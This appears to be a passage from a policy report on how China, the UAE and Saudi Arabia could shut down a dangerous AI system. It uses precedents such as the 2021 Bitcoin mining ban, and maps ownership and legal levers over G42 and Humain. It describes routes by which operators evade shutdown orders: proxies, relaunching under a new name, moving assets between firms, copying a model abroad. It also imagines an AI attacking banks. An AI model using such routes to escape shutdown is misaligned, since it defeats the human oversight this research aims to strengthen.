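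The Megaspeed case is more typical of how fast American enforcement moves. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and didn't blacklist the company until 24 November 2026. Pressure through the chipmaker can be quicker. Earlier that November, Nvidia told its cloud customers that they must sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to a Financial Times report cited in 24 Chasa's *Американци отмениха сделка за 7 млрд. долара с китайска фирма*.

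The new rule has already affected business, mainly by changing who uses the chips. *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Asian data centres that had counted on Chinese customers are trying to sell the capacity to Americans instead, and that the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip has fallen by 7% since the end of October. Datasection had earlier predicted that losing its customer would halt its operations for perhaps a week while it found new ones.

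The rule could also make some Chinese AI harder for foreigners to stop. Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States, where the rule doesn't apply, and some are considering doing so through local entities without obvious ties to China. But they will have difficulty finding large enough clusters that way, and much of the training may move to Huawei's chips inside China. Tan notes that US intelligence agencies may be able to see what Chinese companies do on American clouds. If the work moves to China, the US government will lose that visibility, and neither it nor a host country like Japan will be able to have the machines shut down without Beijing's help.

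## What happened when Chinese authorities ordered services off

Chinese authorities have repeatedly got computing or communications switched off within days of an order. They have been less successful at keeping computing off when operators could profit from restarting and local officials had reasons to ignore it. There is no public case of a Chinese company refusing to stop a powerful AI model, so the evidence comes from cases that only partly resemble such an emergency. The closest precedent for a national shutdown of computing is the 2021 closure of Bitcoin mining.

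### The orders against Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners fill warehouses with specialised machines that compete to solve a mathematical puzzle by guessing, and the winner of each round earns new bitcoins. Like an AI data centre, a mine needs racks of chips, cooling, a network line and a lot of electricity. Its computing power, or hashrate, is the number of guesses it makes each second. One exahash per second (EH/s) is a billion billion guesses per second. *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that China had 75.5% of the world's hashrate in September 2019 and 46% in April 2021.

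In May 2021 the State Council's financial stability committee said it would crack down on Bitcoin mining and trading. The government was worried about speculation and miners' use of coal power. The committee did not name any mines or set a date. Provinces and prefectures turned its statement into orders to the officials who ran industrial parks or to state-owned power companies.

| Place | Who gave the order | What it required | Deadline |
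|---|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | Regional government | Eight measures to drive out miners | Not reported |
| Zhundong industrial park, Xinjiang | The prefecture's planning agency | Park officials to shut every mine | 2 p.m. the same day, 9 June |
| Qinghai | Provincial government | Local officials to close mines | Not reported |
| Yunnan | Provincial energy bureau | Action against mines that bypassed the state grid | Not confirmed |
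| Sichuan | Provincial energy bureau and planning agency | State power companies to cut off 26 named sites and look for others | 20 June for the named sites, two days after the order |

The Zhundong order was the fastest. The park covers 15,500 square kilometres and contained some of the country's largest bitcoin mines, which ran mostly on coal power, according to The Block's *Some bitcoin miners in Xinjiang ordered to shut down* (2021). The prefecture cited a regulation on energy conservation in investment projects, which shows that officials can order a shutdown using a law written for another purpose.

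Sichuan moved more carefully. Early in June its energy bureau asked the state power companies how many mines they supplied and how closing them would affect the hydropower business. On 18 June it told the companies to cut off power to the 26 sites. Chinese media reported that the power stopped at midnight on 20 June, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021). A former miner said that working groups came to check that he and his colleagues had shut down and removed the machines.

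Officials could find those 26 sites easily because most had registered with the government. Sichuan has more hydropower in the rainy season than it can use, so the province had set up industrial parks to attract heavy electricity users, and miners had paid a premium to join. The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply* suggests that registering made them the first targets. Many other mines bought electricity privately from small hydropower plants rather than through the state grid, so State Grid could not cut them off. The order told power companies and local governments to find these mines too.

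The orders also caused confusion. On the day of the Sichuan order, the provincial energy bureau was still checking whether the documents circulating online were genuine, according to Caixin Global's *Sichuan to shutter crypto mining in sweeping crackdown* (2021). China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021) later confirmed the notice but described the 26 sites as suspected mines that officials would close if confirmed. News outlets also reported a complete ban in Yunnan, then withdrew the story because the notice appeared to be fake, according to Fortune (2021). An engineer who received an unexpected order to shut down an AI would also have to work out whether it was genuine, with much less time to check.

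### How much mining stopped

The fall in the world's total hashrate is good evidence that many machines did stop. Analysts estimate hashrate from how quickly the whole network solves puzzles, so miners cannot distort it by hiding their location. It fell by 38% in June 2021, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021), and reached its low on 27 June, about five weeks after the committee's statement. The fall was close to China's share of the network just before the crackdown, so Rauchs inferred that Chinese miners had stopped at about the same time.

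It is much harder to say how many kept going or soon restarted. The best-known estimates come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research centre:

| Month | China's reported share of world hashrate |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |

Miners usually join a pool, a service that combines their computing and divides the earnings. The pool can see each mining facility's internet address, which usually indicates a country. Three or four pools add up their members' hashrate by country and send the totals, without the addresses, to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The centre assumes that the rest of the world's mining is distributed the same way. These pools handled between 32% and 38% of the world's hashrate, according to the centre's *Methodology*.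 Most of them were once based in China, so the sample may have contained too many Chinese miners.

Miners can defeat this method with a virtual private network or a proxy server, which makes them appear to be somewhere else. They normally have little reason to, because the detour slows their connection and a miner who reports a solution late may earn nothing for it. But a sudden ban gives them a strong reason to accept the delay.

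The reported zero probably hid covert mining. China's hashrate figure rose from zero to 30.5 EH/s in one month, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in *Bitcoin mining* (2022), considers it unlikely that miners could find or build that many hidden sites so quickly. The Centre thinks it more likely that many never stopped, but hid behind foreign proxies in July and August and went back to Chinese ones as they grew more confident.

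Some of the missing miners may have been recorded in Ireland and Germany, which together had 9.2% of the reported world total in August, or about 11 EH/s, although Rauchs knew of little or no growth in mining there. Even if all of that hashrate was Chinese, it would explain only about a third of what reappeared in September. The rest could have come from Chinese miners hidden behind IP addresses in countries with real mining industries, such as the United States, or from machines that had shut down and restarted.

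Before the ban, China's 46% share of a network of roughly 150 EH/s would have been about 70 EH/s. By January 2022 its reported share came to about 40 EH/s. If both estimates are roughly right, more than half of the country's pre-ban mining capacity was running seven months after the closure.

Many of the machines that did leave China kept mining abroad. Chinese miners were used to moving their equipment, which they took from Xinjiang to Sichuan each year for cheap power in the rainy season. Between April and August 2021, the American share of the world's hashrate doubled to 35%, and Kazakhstan's more than doubled. The ban cut mining inside China, but the world total had nearly recovered by December, after about half a year.

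### Keeping the mines closed

Beijing kept adding measures after the first shutdown. In September 2021 the central planning agency and ten other bodies issued a notice banning new mines, including any disguised as data centres. The notice also barred power companies, and small hydropower plants in particular, from supplying miners through the grid or private lines, according to China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021). Courts began to refuse to enforce mining contracts. In 2022 two Shanghai government commissions told data centre operators to search their own sites for miners, including among their customers, and to sign a pledge not to take part in mining. Operators that broke the pledge would pay more for electricity and get a negative entry on their credit record.

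State ownership did not guarantee obedience. Ouyang (2021) reported in *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway* that in November 2021 the planning agency announced it would focus its crackdown on industrial-scale mining and mining by state-owned entities, so some of the miners the government was trying to stop belonged to the state.

Mining has continued. In October 2025 the mining company Luxor estimated that China had 14% of the world's hashrate, or about 145 EH/s, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025). Suppliers of mining machines told the newsletter that many machines were going to Xinjiang, but it could not verify this. Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) reported that Luxor's estimate was 12.2% by mid-2026, or about 115 EH/s, and that China was still third in the world. Luxor combines pool data with data on machine sales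 and the software the machines run, according to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026), so its figures are not directly comparable with Cambridge's. They suggest that China now has more hashrate than before the ban, but newer machines also make many more guesses for the same electricity.

Even a later raid was hard to measure. In December 2025 Jack Kong, who runs the chipmaker Nano Labs, claimed that at least 400,000 machines had been shut down in China and that the world had lost about 100 EH/s in a day. *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (Harper, 2025) cited an anonymous source who confirmed the amount and said the central government had ordered an inspection. Days later, *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (TheEnergyMag, 2025) used network data to estimate the loss at only about 20 EH/s. The smaller figure fits better with Luxor's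 estimates, which fell by about 25 EH/s between October and the following March, although low Bitcoin prices were also driving miners out of business.

Harper's figures also show how much electricity miners can use without the authorities stopping them. If 100 EH/s needs 1.3 gigawatts, then 115 EH/s needs about 1.5 gigawatts, more than a large nuclear reactor produces. Local officials or power companies must know about some of this mining.

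### Would an AI developer be easier to stop?

The mining ban is a good test of whether officials can shut down machines whose owners want to keep them running. Miners lost their income, owned expensive equipment that had no other use, and could move or hide. An AI developer that resisted a shutdown would have similar motives.

A developer training a frontier model would be easier to find than most miners. A miner can run a few hundred machines in a shed beside a small dam with an ordinary internet line, but a large training run would not fit there. Few companies in China can train such a model, and officials already know their executives. If the developer's staff refused to stop a training run, the authorities could probably stop it by cutting power to the named site, as in Sichuan.

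A finished model would be much harder to keep off than mining was, because a developer can send a copy abroad over a network, while miners who left China had to ship their machines. An AI shutdown might also need to be more complete. The 2021 closure would have been a success by most standards if it had permanently stopped 90% of the mining, but an AI shutdown might fail if it missed one working copy of a dangerous model.

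The ban also did unusually little damage. No hospital or bank stopped working when a Bitcoin mine lost power, and the Chinese government thought mining contributed little to the economy. Officials could take weeks over the ban because mining was doing no sudden harm. If an AI were attacking other computers, they would have to decide much faster, and cutting the power would do more damage.

### The Xinjiang internet cut

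The authorities accepted much greater disruption in Xinjiang in 2009. On 5 July riots broke out in Urumqi, the regional capital, killing 197 people by the official count. The authorities cut internet access within hours, then blocked text messages and international calls across a region of more than 20 million people. Urumqi's party secretary said publicly that the authorities had cut connections to stop the violence from spreading.

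State-owned telecom companies controlled the lines, so officials did not need any private company to agree. Officials also controlled the restart. People got access to two official news sites in late December and could send text messages again in January 2010. Full internet access returned on 14 May, just over ten months after the cut.

Some residents travelled to neighbouring Gansu province to get online, and people in Xinjiang could still use certain local websites. So the computers inside the region kept working. An AI in a Xinjiang data centre would also keep working after a similar cut today.

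This shutdown is the best evidence that Chinese authorities can keep something off for a long time despite the economic damage. But the people who wanted the internet back had no access to the equipment that could restore it. In an AI emergency, the operator's engineers would have access to the equipment that could restart the system, and an AI that was good at hacking might get access too.

### Features that companies switched off themselves

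Chinese AI companies have several times turned off part of a product without a published order. During the national university entrance exams in June 2025, which about 13 million students took, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the AI developer Moonshot disabled features that could answer questions from photographs of exam papers. Some of the apps showed users a message that this was to keep the exams fair. Companies also suspended AI features during the 2026 exams.

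Officials may have asked for these suspensions in private, or the companies may have wanted to avoid blame for a cheating scandal. Either way, rival companies turned off the same kind of feature across the country for the same few days. The rest of each chatbot stayed available, and students could still use models they had downloaded. Conditions were unusually favourable for the companies, which knew the dates long in advance, lost little business and could turn the features back on when the exams ended.

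Users lost more when companies closed personalised AI agents in July 2026. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, two of the country's main chatbots, had let people create characters with their own personalities, and many users treated these characters as companions. New rules on humanlike AI took effect on 15 July, and both companies chose that date to shut the feature down. Tencent had removed its own custom agents earlier.

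*Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that the rules required platforms to prevent addiction, check whether users were minors and review content more strictly. The rules did not require companies to close every personalised agent. Doubao attributed its decision to a "product adjustment", and an industry commentator told Ma and Zhang that the companies may also have wanted to spend less on products that made little money. *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) presents the closures as forced by the rules, which also say that a service may not aim to replace social interaction.

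The rules were very likely the main reason, given the shared date. But a company that closes a weak product because compliance would be expensive is also making a commercial choice. Alibaba's decision on companions is therefore a poor guide to whether it would withdraw its best model, on which many other businesses depend.

The closure was also incomplete, and slow by emergency standards. The companies gave users more than a week's notice, and Doubao let them export their conversations until October. Some people uploaded old chats to other services to rebuild their companions, and ByteDance encouraged users to move to a separate app with AI characters. The models behind the agents kept running throughout. An operator that wanted to resist a shutdown could deliberately do something similar by closing the product officials had complained about and offering the same model under another name.

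### The campaign against AI products

The CAC, the internet regulator, has also had AI products removed, at least some of them against their operators' wishes. In April 2026 it began a campaign against unregistered models, weak content filters, unlabeled AI-generated material and similar violations. According to Global Times, the CAC reported by July that the authorities had removed over 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents, suspended more than 26,000 accounts and taken down nine illegal open-source datasets.

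The CAC collected complaints from the public, and local regulators worked through the platforms that hosted the products, so the CAC did not have to find each product itself. Beijing's regulator, for example, combined platforms' own inspections with monitoring and checks of individual cases. This let a fairly small number of officials reach thousands of services, but it depended on platforms such as app stores to do much of the inspecting.

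The national total is uncertain. Ma and Zhang say Shanghai's regulator alone removed more than 14,000 agents, which is hard to reconcile with a national total of just over 14,000 products of all kinds. One report may have confused the local and national figures. The CAC's summary also omitted how many illegal products remained, how long each removal took and how many products came back under another name.

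Many of these operators presumably did not want to leave, so the campaign is closer to a contested shutdown than the exam suspensions are. But most were small and needed a larger platform to reach the public, and a platform can remove a gambling agent without asking its creator. Alibaba and ByteDance own both their models and the machines that run them, so officials would have to get the companies themselves to act.

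### The warning about OpenClaw

Officials had fewer options when the danger came from software that people had already downloaded. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent written by an Austrian developer, can manage emails, calendars and other tasks on a person's computer. It became extremely popular in China in early 2026. In March the central government warned state companies and agencies not to install it on office computers, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report carried by Mint. OpenClaw needs broad access to private data and can communicate with outside computers, so an attacker could exploit it.

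At the same time, local governments in Shenzhen, Wuxi and Hefei were offering large subsidies to startups that built products on OpenClaw, and Tencent, Alibaba, MiniMax and Baidu had released compatible tools. Officials in Shenzhen could obey the warning on their own computers and still pay companies to spread the software. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told Bloomberg that Chinese regulators are usually very quick, but that people were adopting such agents faster than regulators could respond.

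The warning covered only state bodies and new installations, and nobody has published figures on how many offices complied. Even a complete ban would have been hard to enforce, because no Chinese operator could switch off every copy. A dangerous model released for anyone to download would pose the same problem.

### Why central orders leak

Political scientists often attribute such contradictions to China's fragmented authority. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study that drew heavily on the energy sector, Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg found that power was split between ministries and provincial governments. A province has the same rank as a ministry, so neither can give the other binding orders, and they have to bargain unless a senior leader intervenes. Xi Jinping has centralised a great deal since then, but the central government still depends on provinces, cities and counties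 to carry out most of its decisions. Under the 2021 notice on mining, for example, the central government coordinated, provinces took overall responsibility, and cities and counties did the work.

Those local governments often benefit from the industry they are supposed to close. Mining gave Sichuan a buyer for electricity it would otherwise have wasted and gave small dams an income. Local officials also need growth and investment to get promoted. A county official who reports a hidden mine may therefore lose revenue and have to explain why he did not find it earlier.

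Xiao Yi, the party secretary of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, went to Germany on the city's behalf to sign a deal with the mining company Genesis Mining for more than $1.6 billion of "supercomputing" data centres. The city was to provide land, resources and political support, according to The Block (2021). Between 2017 and 2021, Xiao gave miners money and electricity while a local company pretended to be in big data and cloud computing. The mining used a tenth of the city's electricity, and Xiao told the company to "put up a performance" when other officials came to inspect it, according to Shen (2023), in *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison for scheme involving bribes*.

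A court sentenced Xiao to life in prison in 2023 for abusing his power and taking about 125 million yuan ($17 million) in bribes. The sentence must have frightened other local leaders. But Xiao had supported the miners for about four years before losing his post, and his case involved large bribes as well as mining, so it is weak evidence of what happens to an official who merely fails to look for miners.

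Beijing can reduce noncompliance by changing how it grades local officials. In *Selective Policy Implementation in Rural China* (1999), Kevin O'Brien and Lianjiang Li found that officials enforced even unpopular policies, such as birth quotas, when their superiors measured the results, and neglected policies that were harder to measure. The planning agency seems to have understood this. Its 2021 notice made the ban on new cryptocurrency mines one of the criteria for judging how well local governments save energy, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). That gave officials a reason to refuse new mines, but also a reason not to report any that opened anyway.

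AI could make the conflict worse. Beijing told local governments to get rid of Bitcoin mines, but it wants them to build AI data centres, and some provinces subsidise the electricity. An official ordered to close one in an emergency may worry about being blamed later for damaging a national priority. If the order names the site and comes from the central leadership, he will probably obey anyway. He has much more freedom if Beijing tells every local government to search for hidden copies of a model, because he would decide how hard to look, and the servers might be in a half-empty data centre that he brought to the area himself.

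## Ruling families, sovereign funds and domestic law in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

An order to shut down the national AI company would involve far fewer people in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh than in China. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs G42, the Abu Dhabi AI group. Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia's crown prince and prime minister, chairs Humain, the kingdom's AI company. Either man could probably have his own company's machines shut down with a phone call, although there is no public record of either doing so. It is much less clear who could shut them down against his wishes.

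### From Sheikh Tahnoon to the server room

Tahnoon is a brother of the UAE's president and a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, the richest of the seven emirates. G42 began in 2018 under his Royal Group, and the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala took a stake in 2020, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. The American investment firm Silver Lake invested $800 million in 2021, and Microsoft also owns a minority stake. Tahnoon's chairmanship of G42 and the state's investment in it are well documented, but G42 does not publish the size of each holding, so outsiders can only infer how the majority is split between the state and his own companies. The split hardly matters for a shutdown, because he could give the order in either case.

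Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting* lists seven directors of G42 at the end of 2025. Tahnoon is the chairman. Two others are Abu Dhabi officials: Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, and Jassem Al Zaabi, whom Silver Lake described in 2021 as chairman of the emirate's finance department. Peng Xiao, the chief executive, gave up American citizenship to become an Emirati. Brad Smith of Microsoft and Egon Durban of Silver Lake come from G42's American investors, and the seventh director is the American lawyer Martin Edelman. If the board decides by simple majority, Tahnoon, the two officials and Xiao could outvote the other three.

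G42 works through subsidiaries, so which one to contact depends on what has to be shut down. Core42 runs a cloud, and its engineers can use the control plane to cut off a single customer. Khazna builds data centres and leases them to others, including Microsoft. Its staff can cut the power to a hall but would not normally have the logins for a tenant's machines. The state-owned telecom company e& used to own 40% of Khazna but agreed in 2025 to sell its stake for $2.2 billion. G42 is Khazna's majority owner, and Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX are minority shareholders, according to MEED's *Khazna confirms MGX and Silver Lake as shareholders*.

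In late 2024, G42 representatives told American researchers touring one of the company's data centres that its security matched normal American commercial standards, according to *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. That does not suggest the government has a separate shutdown switch. An order from Tahnoon to shut the centre down would still have to reach an employee with the right access.

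Mubadala and MGX are less directly involved in running AI infrastructure. Mubadala, G42 and Abu Dhabi's AI council founded MGX in March 2024 to invest in AI, with plans for $100 billion in assets. MGX, which Tahnoon heads, helped finance OpenAI's Stargate project in the United States. In March 2026 Judan, another company Tahnoon chairs, agreed to buy 50.1% of Alpha Wave Global, an American firm with stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The National's *IHC's Judan buys stake in OpenAI investor Alpha Wave* (2026). These investments may bring Abu Dhabi profits and some information about the developers, but they do not give it operational control of a model running in Virginia.

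The closest thing to a test of Tahnoon's control is G42's removal of Chinese equipment to keep its access to American technology. A G42 representative told the researchers that the company had scrapped $1.7–2 billion worth of Chinese hardware, some of it from Huawei. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched some of the Huawei equipment being removed. This is decent evidence that G42's leaders can get installed machines disconnected when they have a strong enough reason. But a lot of the equipment had already lost much of its value, and G42 removed it to get better chips.

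G42 also said it had sold its investments in Chinese companies. CSIS cites a July 2024 Bloomberg report that the investments had gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi fund that Tahnoon also oversees. Someone who controls several companies can meet a demand on one of them by moving the asset to another. There is no evidence that anyone has done this with a dangerous AI model, but a shutdown order that named only G42 would not prevent it.

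### When the chairman is also the security adviser

Tahnoon's two jobs could save a lot of time. In China, a company has to report an incident to officials, who must then decide what to do and persuade the company's managers. Tahnoon could hear about a threat from the intelligence services and order G42 to respond without having to persuade another owner or regulator. He also chairs Abu Dhabi's AI council, which sets the emirate's AI policy and has included Peng Xiao.

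The same arrangement creates a conflict of interest, because the official who judges the severity of the danger also chairs the company that would lose money from a shutdown. If G42's AI were attacking a foreign bank, he would have to weigh the bank's losses against the harm a shutdown would do to G42's reputation and customers. An independent regulator might also make the wrong decision, but it would not have this conflict of interest.

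The conflict would be worse if the AI were doing security work, because the officials responsible for stopping a dangerous system might be the ones who wanted it running. According to CSIS, G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of DarkMatter, a state-controlled company involved in hacking and surveillance of journalists and activists. It is not publicly known whether G42 runs AI for the intelligence services today.

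It is also unclear how Tahnoon's beliefs about AI would affect his decision. A foreign official told CSIS's researchers that Tahnoon expects AI to be able to do any human-level job soon. That belief might lead him to take a warning more seriously than most ministers would, or make him more reluctant to switch off a system that gives his country an advantage.

### From the crown prince to Humain's machines

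Mohammed bin Salman formally holds even more of the relevant posts. He is prime minister, leads Humain and chairs its majority owner, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), which is the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. He also chairs the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia designates 2026 as the Year of AI*. SDAIA is the main body overseeing AI in the kingdom.

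Humain's other shareholder is the state oil company, Aramco. PIF and Aramco signed a non-binding outline of the deal in October 2025 and announced on 1 November 2026 that the deal had closed. Aramco now owns 49% and PIF 51%, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*. Aramco is paying about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026 and contributing some of its AI and computing assets. It plans to use Humain's services across its oil, gas and chemicals businesses. That could make a complete shutdown more expensive for the state, because it might interrupt work at a company that provides much of the government's revenue.

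Humain's plans matter more than the machines it has now. The November announcement gives a target of 3 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030, although *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) had reported a target of 1.9 gigawatts for the same year. All the data centres in Saudi Arabia together had a capacity of only 0.467 gigawatts in early 2026. Contracts that Humain has not yet signed will therefore determine who can switch off most of its future equipment.

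Some of those contracts will put other companies' engineers in the server room. In October 2026 Humain and its partner DataVolt announced a preliminary agreement for Nebius, an Amsterdam-based AI cloud company, to take up to 50 megawatts of capacity at a campus in Neom, the new city on the Red Sea, starting in late 2027. Nebius would presumably run its own cloud there, so the crown prince would need Nebius's staff to cut off a single customer.

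### What outside investors could block

PIF wants its companies to rely less on state money, so Humain is looking for private investors. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, aims to list the company in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. Hancock also cites a Bloomberg report from September 2026 that Humain wants to raise $2.5 billion from local and global investors for a data centre fund. A separate fund would pay for chips and other computing equipment, according to EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026).

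Neither Humain nor G42 has published its shareholder agreement, so outsiders don't know what the minority investors can veto. Company law gives a rough idea. In the UAE, a company generally needs 75% of the votes to change its articles or wind itself up, so investors with more than a quarter could block either step. Saudi law requires at least two-thirds for similar decisions, so Aramco's 49% is enough to block them. Investors often also negotiate a veto over matters such as selling a large part of the business.

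Switching off a data centre for a day would not normally be on such a list, because managers make that decision. A shutdown lasting months might be, if it amounted to closing the business. Even then, Aramco is a state company and would be unlikely to defy the crown prince. An American investor such as Microsoft might object more strongly, but it could do little in the first few hours unless its own staff ran the machines.

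Lenders may be a bigger obstacle to a shutdown than shareholders. Humain plans to sign up customers first and use their contracts to attract debt and outside investment. If it cut those customers off, they might be able to stop paying, and Humain might then break the terms of its loans. The state could compensate everyone, but an executive who has to decide at short notice may not know whether it will.

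### Networks and electricity

Both states also control companies that could cut off a data centre from outside. The shares below are approximate and date from around the end of 2025.

| Service | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Largest telecom operator | e&: a federal sovereign wealth fund, 60% | stc: PIF, 62% |
| Second operator | du: the same federal fund, half; Dubai Holding, a fifth | Mobily: the UAE's e&, 28%; mostly other investors |
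| Electricity | TAQA in Abu Dhabi and DEWA in Dubai: each majority-owned by its emirate's government | Saudi Electricity Company: PIF, 75% |

In Saudi Arabia, PIF is the majority owner of the AI company Humain, the largest telecom operator, stc, and the electricity company. It could push for a shutdown through any of the three. Stc's subsidiary Center3 is also Humain's partner in a Riyadh data centre. The main exception is the telecom operator Mobily, in which PIF does not hold a majority. Officials who wanted to cut every line to a building might need the telecoms regulator to order Mobily to disconnect its own.

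Control in the UAE is more divided than Tahnoon's posts suggest. Each emirate has its own ruling family, and Dubai's government controls Dubai's electricity supply. Tahnoon could ask Dubai to cut power to a data centre, and it would probably agree in a real emergency, but he does not own the utility or run the emirate. His connections are stronger in Abu Dhabi, where G42 is based. Al Zaabi, who sits on Tahnoon's board at G42, became chairman of e&, the country's largest telecom company, in 2021, so Tahnoon may be able to reach the company through him.

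### Legal powers over telecoms and data centres

Neither country appears to have a law designed to stop a dangerous AI. The UAE would have to rely on its telecoms licences, criminal law and general emergency powers. Its 2021 cybercrime law lets courts confiscate equipment used in an offence and close websites, which could help after an AI attack but would probably be too slow to stop one. Under the constitution, the president can declare martial law only with the agreement of the cabinet and the Supreme Council, made up of the rulers of the seven emirates, so this formal route involves many more people than calling G42.

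No obvious provision in UAE law lets Tahnoon, as national security adviser, order a private company to close a data centre. His power over G42 comes from his chairmanship and his place in the ruling family. If he wanted an American company in Dubai to stop its machines, he would probably have to act through the police, a regulator or the emirate's government. Emergency services can also act directly, as the fire department did when it cut the power to the burning AWS data centre in March 2026.

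Saudi Arabia has no law specifically on AI, according to *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a guide from the international law firm CMS. The AI guidelines from the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) are not binding by themselves. The Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST) regulates telecoms, cloud services and data centres, and the National Cybersecurity Authority enforces security rules and deals with incidents. The guide does not mention a specific power to shut down an AI system.

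The king's emergency powers are much broader. Article 62 of the Basic Law of 1992 lets him take urgent measures against a danger to the kingdom's safety, and these could include almost any shutdown. The power formally belongs to the king, but the crown prince could probably get his approval easily.

Both countries have used telecom operators to put pressure on a foreign technology company. In August 2010 the UAE's regulator said it would suspend BlackBerry's messaging, email and web services from 11 October, because the company sent encrypted data abroad, where Emirati officials could not monitor it. The regulator dropped the plan three days before the deadline and said BlackBerry now complied with its rules. The Saudi regulator also ordered operators to stop BlackBerry's messenger in August 2010, and users lost the service for a few hours before the regulator let it continue.

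These cases are good evidence that the regulators can get a foreign service cut off inside their countries. They are weaker evidence that the regulators could shut down AI infrastructure, because BlackBerry's servers were abroad and kept running. Both governments also wanted access to BlackBerry's data more than they wanted to end the service.

Private owners in Saudi Arabia have another reason to obey. In November 2017 the king put the crown prince in charge of an anti-corruption committee that could arrest people and freeze their assets without following existing laws. Within hours, security forces began detaining princes, ministers and some of the country's richest businessmen, many of whom later gave up money or property to settle their cases. The owner of a private Saudi data centre would probably not expect a court to protect him if he refused an order from the crown prince.

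### The draft Global AI Hub Law

Saudi Arabia has proposed giving up some of this control to attract foreign customers. On 14 April 2025, CST published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would let foreign governments and companies keep data in Saudi data centres under foreign law. Commentators call these sites "data embassies". The draft mentions AI only in its title, but it covers applications and infrastructure as well as data, so it could apply to a data centre that runs AI.

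A "hub" can be a whole data centre or a physically separate part of one, as Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) explains. The draft has three kinds:

| Hub | Who runs it | Whose law applies | When Saudi authorities could step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own use | That government's | In emergencies, such as a fire or a national emergency |
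| Extended | An approved private operator | The foreign country's, under an agreement with Saudi Arabia | Probably as for private hubs, unless the parties agree otherwise |
| Virtual | A service provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia | The customer's home country's, for the customer's content | When hosting or processing the content could harm Saudi Arabia or another state, or interfere in another state's affairs |

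A private hub would be the hardest to stop. According to O'Connell's *KSA* (2025), the hub's premises, staff and data would have protections similar to an embassy's, and Saudi Arabia would promise to safeguard its connections and resources. If a foreign government's AI in a private hub started attacking banks in Kuwait, Saudi officials would need to argue that this was a national emergency in Saudi Arabia before they could enter. They could physically cut the power from outside, but that would probably break the promise to safeguard the hub's resources.

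It is less certain how far these protections would extend to private operators. Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) says the rules for private hubs would also apply to extended ones unless the parties agreed otherwise. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) finds the wording on privileges for extended hubs less clear.

Officials could act more easily against a virtual hub. A foreign court could issue binding orders about a customer's data, and Saudi authorities would help enforce its final orders. But Saudi authorities could still act if they reasonably considered the hosting or processing harmful to their own country or any other, according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*. The attack on Kuwaiti banks would fit that description well. A company incorporated in Saudi Arabia would also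 run the hub, so officials would know whom to contact.

The Council of Ministers, or its delegate, could also end a hub arrangement to protect national security. The crown prince chairs the Council's meetings, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* (2026) reports. But a virtual hub would keep its legal protections for 120 days, or longer if the termination notice set a longer period, to give customers time to move. That would be more than enough time for the owner of a dangerous model to copy it to another country. For private and extended hubs, the agreement with the foreign government would set the period.

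Saudi officials might not have to wait 120 days. The draft says that nothing in it should be read as harming the kingdom's safety or national security, so they could argue that their emergency powers still applied during that period. A foreign government that had moved its computing to Riyadh because of the promised protections might strongly disagree.

The draft is not yet law. CMS lists it as not enacted, and there was no public sign by late November 2026 that this had changed. It would take effect 60 days after publication in the official gazette, according to the law firm Reed Smith. For now, a foreign company's data centre in Saudi Arabia is subject to ordinary Saudi law.

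### Personal rule and party rule

As few as three people might be able to shut down part of G42's own cloud: Tahnoon, Peng Xiao and an engineer at Core42. At Humain, the equivalent chain would be the crown prince, Amin and an engineer. Neither company has published an emergency procedure, so both chains are inferred from who holds which job. In China, several agencies might have to discuss who should call Alibaba's chief executive before any senior official did so.

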